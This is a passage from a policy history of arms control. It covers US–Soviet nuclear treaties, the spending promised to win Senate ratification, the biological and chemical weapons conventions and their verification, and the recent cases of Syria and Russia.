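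### Who kept the bomb and the industry

The NPT fixed the number of countries entitled to nuclear weapons but did not limit how many weapons they could have. When it opened for signature in 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union together had nearly 40,000 warheads. The world's total kept growing, reaching about 70,000 by 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because of American and Russian agreements and the end of the Cold War.

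People who value the treaty disagree about how much slow disarmament matters for proliferation. Scheinman (2021) describes the link between disarmament and nonproliferation as the source of the treaty's most intense disputes. Some members see slow disarmament as bad faith, while others blame poor relations between the major powers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said after the 2026 conference that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises if the nuclear-weapon states did not keep theirs. The record since 1970 gives her warning only limited support, because very few countries have left the treaty or cheated, despite slow disarmament. Members seem to have stayed mostly for their own security and trade.

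The treaty may even have helped the war economies of the five existing nuclear states by making their arsenals easier to justify. It removed many potential rivals and gave the five a recognised legal status. The obligation to negotiate has never required any of them to close a warhead factory or cancel a missile. In 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years.

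## US–Soviet arms treaties and the weapons industry they left in place

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate but did not specify what to cut. The United States and the Soviet Union settled that in a series of agreements that began in 1963, the last of which expired in February 2026. The number of warheads eventually fell by more than four-fifths, but most of the laboratories and missile factories stayed open, and American presidents repeatedly promised them more money to win Senate approval for a treaty.

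| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Missiles themselves |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
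| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, for each side | Warheads in storage |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, for each side | Stored and short-range warheads, new models of missile |

### How testing moved underground

The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, by the Arms Control Association's count. Fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban missile crisis that October made the American and Soviet governments keen to ease tensions. But a ban on all tests required a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets, who suspected spying, offered no more than three. The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspectors. They then finished the treaty in only twelve days,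 according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The National Security Archive calls the treaty a public health success, but adds that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The United States had carried out about 300 tests by the end of 1962, and carried out more than 700 others before it stopped in 1992.

Those tests contributed directly to the next stage of the arms race. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said the tests since 1963 had made two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, far more effective than they could otherwise have been. Each missile carried several warheads that could hit separate targets.

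### Counting launchers while warheads multiplied

SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The negotiators limited launchers because each country could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. That left the number of warheads unlimited, and both countries put more on each missile.

The United States put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles. This raised the number of warheads to 1,650 without adding launchers. Poseidon submarine missiles could carry ten or more warheads each. The number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s, to about 10,000, and the Soviet total at least tripled.

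The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, should have weakened the case for putting several warheads on a missile. One reason for doing so was to overwhelm the other side's defences, and the treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, later reduced to one. But the new missiles were already in production. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

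### Destroying missiles and keeping the factories

The INF Treaty went much further than a freeze. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, while inspectors watched. Inspectors were also stationed outside one missile plant in each country for thirteen years. American negotiators had devised their sensor because of continued production at the Soviet plant, in Votkinsk near the Urals. That plant later made Russia's Yars and Bulava long-range missiles and the shorter-range Iskanders that Russia has fired at Ukraine.

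The treaty let each side remove and keep the nuclear warheads before destroying these missiles. American laboratories rebuilt the Pershing II warheads as bombs for aircraft.

START I, signed in 1991, finally reduced the number of deployed long-range warheads, and New START reduced it further. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). On a typical visit to a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered objects, which showed how many warheads the missile carried without revealing their design. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that rivals can accept this kind of inspection.

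The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. The United States and Russia each now have somewhat more than 5,000, including retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Together they still hold about 86 per cent of the world's total.

The treaties explain only part of the fall in warhead numbers. By the US government's count, the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994, but START I did not take effect until December 1994. Many of the warheads cut were short-range weapons, which START I did not cover. George H. W. Bush withdrew most of those on his own initiative in 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts. George W. Bush later halved the American stockpile again, under a 2002 treaty that limited only deployed warheads and had no inspections of its own.

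Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made the plutonium cores of American warheads, stopped production in 1989 after the FBI raided it for environmental crimes, not because of a treaty.

### The price of ratification

The American constitution requires two-thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. A president with 60 votes needs seven more, and undecided senators can ask for something in return for theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* says that debate on a treaty seldom changes votes but bargaining often does. Military leaders have similar leverage, because undecided senators want their assurance that the treaty is safe.

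In exchange for approving a treaty, senators usually ask for spending on whatever it does not limit. The base-closure law had ruled out this kind of trading, but senators can attach conditions to their approval of a treaty.

The Partial Test Ban set the pattern. In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed to support it if the government adopted four "safeguards". (These have nothing to do with the inspections of civilian nuclear material that share the name.) The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists them:

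- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere at short notice;
- better equipment for detecting Soviet violations.

The Chiefs did not give a figure for the cost. They worried most that a "euphoria in the West" would make the public and the allies less willing to pay for defence. They also saw advantages in the treaty, including a chance to deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing. They expected the Soviets to strain their economy by using underground tests to try to catch up in small nuclear weapons. The Chiefs could therefore support the treaty while expecting the arms race to continue.

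In September, Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that he would carry out the safeguards. This won over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the treaty passed by 80 votes to 19.

In 1972 Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, likewise told Congress that he could support the SALT agreements only if it also funded new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. In June 1979 Jimmy Carter approved the ten-warhead MX missile days before he signed SALT II. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but the United States built the missile.

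### Paying the laboratories to stop testing

When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its weapons laboratories were given a research program to replace the tests. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing in 1992, and the next year it set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Scientists would check ageing warheads with supercomputers, laser experiments and tests that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the program for ten years. One of its facilities, a giant laser at the Livermore laboratory in California, cost about $3.5 billion.

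Clinton made this programme one of six safeguards for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would also have banned underground tests. Joe Biden, then a senator, argued in 1999 that the Senate should write the safeguards into its approval so that they would bind every later president. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, but the laboratories kept the programme.

Not all of these promises lasted. In 1976 Gerald Ford reduced the readiness to test in the atmosphere because underground tests had proved useful, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it. The promises to maintain laboratories and detection equipment lasted much longer. The detection equipment also made a stricter test ban easier to verify, so at least one of the sceptics' demands helped arms control.

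The largest bargain came in 2010. To win Republican votes for New START, Barack Obama pledged $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear laboratories and warhead plants, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. The main Republican negotiator, Jon Kyl of Arizona, had pushed for much of this money and then voted against the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans in favour.

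Obama would probably have had to spend much of the money even without a treaty. The submarines and missiles dated mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, so any president had to replace them or give them up. The pledge made giving them up politically harder. Congress provided less than the pledged amount for a few years after budget caps took effect, then provided more. Annual spending on the warhead laboratories and plants rose from $6.4 billion in 2010 to about $19 billion in 2025.

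### What the arsenal costs now

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimates that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. Of that, $357 billion is for running the forces and $309 billion is for replacing missiles, submarines, bombers and their warheads. Another $72 billion is for laboratories and plants, $79 billion for command and warning systems, and $129 billion for likely cost overruns.

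The office updates its estimate every two years. The figures below for 2015 come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBO Estimates Costs of Nuclear Forces*, and the later ones come from the office's own reports, including *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028* and *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032*.

| Ten years from | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $348 billion |
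| 2017 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | $946 billion |

New START was in force throughout, with unchanged limits. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, but prices rose by only about a third between 2015 and 2025, so the real cost still roughly doubled. Much of the increase comes from replacing almost everything at once after decades of extending the life of old weapons. A limit on numbers does little to reduce this cost, because the government has to pay for designing a new missile whether it deploys 300 or 400.

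Even $946 billion is probably too low. Jonathan Landay of Reuters notes that it excludes an 81 per cent cost overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based missile that will replace Minuteman III. The Pentagon now expects Sentinel to cost about $141 billion. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2020 as the only bidder. Boeing had dropped out after Northrop bought one of the two American makers of large solid-fuel rocket motors, a late consequence of the mergers that began in the 1990s.

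### States that defend their missiles

The silos are spread over Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, and a base in Utah maintains the missiles. These six states have twelve senators, more than a third of the number needed to block a treaty. Several of them work together in the bipartisan ICBM (intercontinental ballistic missile) Coalition.

The coalition influenced how the Pentagon met New START's limits. The Pentagon cut deployed land-based missiles from 450 to 400, but in 2014 it decided to keep the fifty empty silos ready to receive missiles again instead of destroying them, as the treaty allowed. Members of the coalition had already secured a ban on spending money even to study the environmental effects of closing silos. Congress has since repeatedly barred the Pentagon from going below 400 missiles.

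Besides their economic argument, the senators argue that silos scattered over thousands of square miles may discourage an attack, because an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them. Critics answer that submarines are much harder to find and can deter an attack on their own.

Communities seem much more likely to defend a base they already depend on than to ask for a new one. Jimmy Carter planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, which would have taken over much of the desert. Ranchers objected, the Mormon church came out against the plan in 1981, and Ronald Reagan dropped it.

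### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty was the first to end. It let either side leave on six months' notice if it named the extraordinary events that had put its supreme interests at risk. Like the other seven international agreements surveyed by Finke, including START, it did not say in advance what would count as success and end its limits. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty lapsed the following June. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. SALT I had left those missiles unlimited thirty years earlier.

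Vladimir Putin later presented a series of new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to American missile defences. In 2025 Donald Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a much larger defence that the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. He said it would cost $175 billion.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when Trump withdrew the United States over Russian cheating. In 2014 the United States had accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge but later deployed the missile. Some American officials also wanted missiles of the banned type for use against China, which the treaty did not bind. Sixteen days after the withdrawal, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

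Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. Each country then had to rely mostly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

New START expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Putin had offered to keep observing the limits while they negotiated a replacement, but Trump rejected the offer, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of agreement that would include China.

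Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said New START was not extended because Washington wanted to use its spare nuclear capability, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He was probably referring to stored warheads that the United States could put back on its missiles. The United States has this capacity because the treaties limited deployed warheads and left the rest in storage.

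### The Shenzhen summit

By September 2026 no talks had begun. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said they should have started "yesterday", because the subject would need long negotiations between experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. Their declaration, printed in China Military's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three are about reforming the United Nations, producing more petroleum and restraining the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeat Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

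The leaders set no limits and, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, no timetable. Kimball points out that the United States, China and Russia have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

There were a few signs that positions might be shifting. Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Neither of these is a commitment, and China has backed out of talks before. After one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, it declined to continue because of American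 arms sales to Taiwan.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with warnings before missile launches, which the United States and Russia still give each other under an older agreement. A more ambitious step would be for the United States, Russia and China to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this because it is unlikely to reach 700. A cap that a country does not expect to reach would restrict it very little and would not shrink its weapons industry.

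### Did the treaties reduce the arms economy?

Defenders of these treaties mostly judge them by whether they reduced the danger of war. Under New START the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. Knowing how many warheads the other side had deployed meant that neither had to plan for the worst case, which may have prevented some spending, though nobody can now measure how much. The ABM Treaty is the most likely to have saved money, because without it both countries might have built large defences and then more missiles to get past them. The United States built only one missile-defence site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months of finishing it.

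By contrast, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal, who had spent years negotiating with the superpowers, concluded in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that they used arms control to regulate their competition and keep their lead over everyone else. SALT I fits her description closely. The INF and START I treaties, signed after her book appeared, fit it less well because they eliminated thousands of missiles.

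Her criticism has held up better on the arms economy. American spending on nuclear forces fell steeply in the 1990s, along with the rest of the defence budget, but it fell because the Cold War had ended. When the missiles wore out, the government still had the laboratories, contractors and senators it needed to replace them, and the treaties allowed it.

One agreement did try to put bomb material to civilian use. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, and the United States began building a plant in South Carolina to turn its share into fuel for power stations. Costs ran far over budget, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016. The United States cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018, although South Carolina's politicians fought to save the jobs. The government is now converting the building into a factory for the plutonium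 cores of new warheads.

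## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) went further than the US–Soviet nuclear treaties because each outlawed a whole class of weapon. They also had to deal with much larger civilian industries. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a solvent used in ink can be made into mustard gas. Of the two, only the chemical convention has inspectors, and chemical companies helped write the rules those inspectors follow.

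### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He did so even though the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could infect people across very large areas.

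Officials who reviewed the programme doubted that the United States would ever need biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they are nearly useless in battle, and the wind can blow them the wrong way. The country already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anybody used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear bombs.

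Proliferation gave him another reason. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Henry Kissinger, argued that biological weapons could let small, poor states cheaply kill as many people as a nuclear attack. A rich country that already had nuclear weapons had nothing to gain by showing them how to do this.

Nixon also had financial and political reasons to end the biological programme, though it was too small for its cancellation to save much. Nerve gas from an army test site in Utah had apparently killed some 6,000 sheep in 1968, and protesters were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons let Nixon make a popular gesture while keeping all US chemical weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolished the official term "chemical and biological warfare" so that officials would discuss the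 two programmes separately.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making biological weapons but had few allies. The programme depended mainly on one research centre and one production plant, and no group of senators defended it as the ICBM Coalition defends missile silos. Some officials tried to keep toxins (poisons that living things produce) by classing them as chemicals, but Nixon renounced those too in February 1970.

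Both main sites were put to civilian use. Part of Fort Detrick, the research centre in Maryland, became a cancer laboratory, while the army kept another part for research on defence against germs. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Byron, 2012) describes the cancer laboratory as the country's leading one, though Byron worked for the Nixon Foundation. The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, became a federal centre for studying the effects of toxic substances on health. This is one of the cleanest conversions of a weapons programme on record. It worked partly because the government was the customer for the new work as well as the old. The government was declaring a "war on cancer" at the time and needed laboratories.

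The United States had destroyed nearly all of its stockpile by 1973. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA official had ignored the president's order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory. A foreign government had little chance of checking compliance if even the president could not be sure that his own agencies had complied.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They had nine months to destroy what they held or divert it to peaceful use.

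This wording defines what is banned by its purpose, so it covers organisms created after 1972. But it also means that possessing anthrax does not prove a violation, since a laboratory may be using it to test a vaccine. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. An early British draft had provided for UN investigations, but the Soviets would not accept them. The Americans did not insist, because they had already decided to give up their biological weapons regardless of what other countries did.

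The Soviet Union signed the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, but broke it from the start. While other countries were giving up biological weapons, it began "a massive expansion" of a programme dating from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that was presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and did make some medicines.

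In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek told Congress that as Biopreparat's deputy head he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, more than half of the whole programme, which would put the total below 64,000 people. Alibek was working for an American contractor when he testified, and some specialists think he exaggerated parts of his story. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar account, with five military sites and nearly fifty institutes and factories working under the cover of civilian bodies such as the ministries of health and agriculture. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) records that the Pentagon later paid to dismantle the world's largest anthrax plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

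Western governments had a warning in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Meselson, among others, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He finally got permission to investigate in 1992, and his team showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

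The programme's size became known only through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek followed in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed, and Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to end it and allow visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and outsiders have never seen the main military sites.

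Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans must be cheating too, and many believed it. Alibek later wrote that he changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and other American sites and found no weapons programme. It is hard to know whether such a visit in 1975 would have changed anything in Moscow, because the generals who wanted the weapons may not have cared what the Americans were doing. But the treaty provided no evidence that any honest Soviet officials could have used against the generals.

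### The inspection plan of 2001

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, an international body would have visited some of them at random, and members could have requested an investigation if they suspected a violation.

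The United States rejected the draft that July and said that redrafting would not help. Its objections resembled the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe. It argued that the visits were unlikely to catch a cheat, who could sterilise a fermenter in a few hours and remove the evidence, but that they might reveal American plans for defence against biological attack and the research of American drug companies. The companies had lobbied against random visits because a stolen microbe can contain years of research.

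America's allies answered that nobody expected certainty, and that declarations and visits would at least make a secret programme more expensive and riskier to run. The American position also became harder to defend in September 2001, when the *New York Times* revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive, and it may well have been, but a Soviet official could have said the same about much of Biopreparat.

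Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at Fort Detrick's defensive laboratory, who had killed himself before any trial. Federal spending on defence against biological attack rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion. The ban had eliminated American biological weapons, but a new set of laboratories and contractors now depended on the threat of attack by others for their funding.

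Negotiations on verification have resumed but are moving slowly. A working group met in August 2026 for the second-to-last time before a review conference in 2027. It had five days of talks left to settle its recommendations, including those on compliance and verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members were still arguing over how far a country may restrict exports of biological materials and technology.

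### How the chemical convention sorts an industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes it to poison people, with exceptions such as police use of tear gas. But its negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

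The schedules focus on chemicals that are close to being weapons and have few other uses. Senator Joe Biden explained the effect on American industry at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

| Group | What it covers | Yearly amount that triggers the rules | Expected in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin, and chemicals one step away with almost no civilian use | Very small | 11 facilities |
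| Schedule 2 | Direct ingredients with limited civilian use | 1 ton for most | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3 | Ingredients with wide civilian use | 30 tons, producers only | About 100 facilities |
| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon-based chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine; producers only | Up to 1,800 companies |

Oil refineries, explosives makers, plastics companies and breweries are exempt. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*, most of the companies in the bottom row only had to tick a box showing the range of quantities they made, without naming the chemicals.

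### One chemical from declaration to inspection

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that even makers of ballpoint pens may come under the convention, because some ink solvents are also ingredients of mustard gas. One of them, thiodiglycol, can be turned into mustard gas in a single chemical step. In 1989 Alcolac, a chemical company in Baltimore, pleaded guilty to exporting thiodiglycol illegally after shipments had reached Iran during its war with Iraq.

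Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, so an ink factory that uses more than a tonne in a year has to declare it. The company reports how much it bought, used and exported, and what it expects to use next year. Its government passes the figures to the OPCW. If one country reports selling 50 tonnes to another and the buyer reports receiving 30, officials can ask why the figures differ.

A plant that handles more than 10 tonnes a year can also expect routine inspections. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice, and the visit lasts up to four days. Inspectors look at where the chemical arrives, where the factory stores it and which vessels it enters, and compare the stock with the books. If the factory began the year with 5 tonnes, bought 60 and has 8 left, it should have used 57. If its ink is one-tenth thiodiglycol, that should have made 570 tonnes of ink. If the sales and stock records account for only 470,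 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol are missing, and the company has to explain where they went.

Inspectors can also analyse samples for traces of mustard gas or other banned chemicals. A full analysis might reveal the recipe for the ink, so the OPCW can run its instruments with software that recognises only the chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides everything else. This is about as close as any treaty has come to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals only whether a state is complying.

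Routine inspections cover only the plants that a country has declared. To check for secret ones, any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW can inspect any place in another member's territory. The host gets as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors land. It cannot refuse, though three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request. The host can cover equipment or close some rooms under "managed access", as long as it finds another way to show that it is not cheating. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, even when governments openly accused each other of cheating. They may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

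### Why the chemical companies helped

American chemical companies, with sales of more than $365 billion a year, had very little to lose from a ban. They did not make chemical weapons, as their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate. The army had produced the weapons in its own plants. In 1990, when it needed a common industrial chemical for new nerve-gas shells, two of the companies that made the chemical refused to sell it, apparently without harming their business.

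American chemical companies had more to lose from staying outside the convention. It requires members to restrict trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members, so American exporters would have suffered if the United States had not ratified it. Their trade association put the possible loss at about $600 million a year. The companies also wanted to distance themselves from firms like Alcolac. They already worked under strict American export controls that foreign competitors did not always face, and Frederick Webber, the association's president, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty made other nations do "what we are already doing".

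By then the industry had been working on the treaty for about twenty years. It tested inspection procedures in real plants, and the Bureau of Export Administration revised its declaration forms after trying them on companies. Much of this work went into protecting trade secrets. Each regularly inspected plant would have a "facility agreement" setting out where inspectors could go and what they could see, and the company could attend the negotiations over it. The American government could reject individual inspectors, and would get a search warrant if an owner refused entry. The U.S. Code exempts confidential business information collected under the treaty from freedom-of-information requests.

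Opponents thought the association spoke only for large companies. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, noted that the association represented 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. Donald Rumsfeld, who had been defence secretary under Gerald Ford, told the committee that big companies get along well with big government, and that their ability to handle regulation keeps smaller competitors out. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Heritage Foundation suspected the industry of wanting to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran.

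Rumsfeld's general point is reasonable, but it matters less here because about 200 facilities faced both reporting and inspections, and most of them belonged to the association's members. Another association, of some 260 mainly small chemical companies, also supported the treaty, according to *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

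### Destroying the stockpiles

On 7 July 2023 workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical weapon in the American stockpile, which was also the last declared by any OPCW member. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW (2023). VOA reports that this was the first time an international body had verified the elimination of a whole declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

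Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of 2007 for destroying them, with a possible extension to 2012, and both countries missed both dates. Russia finished in 2017, with some foreign funding. The American effort cost around $40 billion, roughly twenty times the army's estimate in the mid-1980s and more than $1.4 million per tonne.

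Most of the American delay came from domestic choices. Congress would not let the army move the weapons between states, so the army needed a separate plant at each depot. People living near the depots feared emissions from the incinerators, and in Kentucky and Colorado they persuaded Congress to pay for a different method. Disarmament became a government programme that lasted more than thirty years, with its own contractors and jobs. Nobody seems to have prolonged it on purpose, but the contractors had little reason to hurry.

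The convention also required members to destroy or convert the factories that had made chemical weapons. Members declared 97, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful work, with the OPCW's permission and under its inspection.

### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. But Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some back and went on using chemical weapons in the civil war. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any country.

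As with Biopreparat, a full account became possible only after a change of government. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors into sites that had been closed to them. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects about a hundred more. In May 2026 inspectors announced finding dozens of hidden bombs and rockets. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, said in November that inspectors had since verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014. She said they had also found more equipment that month.

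The money for the search may run out before all the sites have been checked. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that several members, notably the United States, are late with their dues, and that Dallafior has warned that the OPCW may have to cut back its work in Syria.

Russia's violations are of a different kind. Less than six months after it finished destroying its declared stockpile, a nerve agent from the Soviet-designed Novichok family poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after handling a discarded container of the agent. Britain also blames Russia for poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020 and says it is highly likely that he was killed in 2024 with the toxin epibatidine. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and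 two laboratories over these chemicals, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies all the accusations.

A system that counts only quantities of a tonne or more cannot detect the few grams needed for a murder. Novichok agents were not on the schedules until 2020. Britain also accuses Russian troops of using riot control agents, which the convention forbids in war, against Ukrainian soldiers. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero calls Russia "the gravest threat to the Convention" and raises reports of chemical attacks in Sudan.

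### Why states gave these weapons up

Many people credit moral disgust for the bans, but stigma seems to affect how openly governments behave more than what they keep in storage. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, after the horrors of the First World War, and the political scientist Richard Price has argued that a taboo grew up around it. Governments accused of using chemical weapons nearly always deny it, which suggests that the stigma has some force. But the superpowers built up about 70,000 tonnes of these weapons despite the taboo, and Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s with almost no diplomatic consequences.

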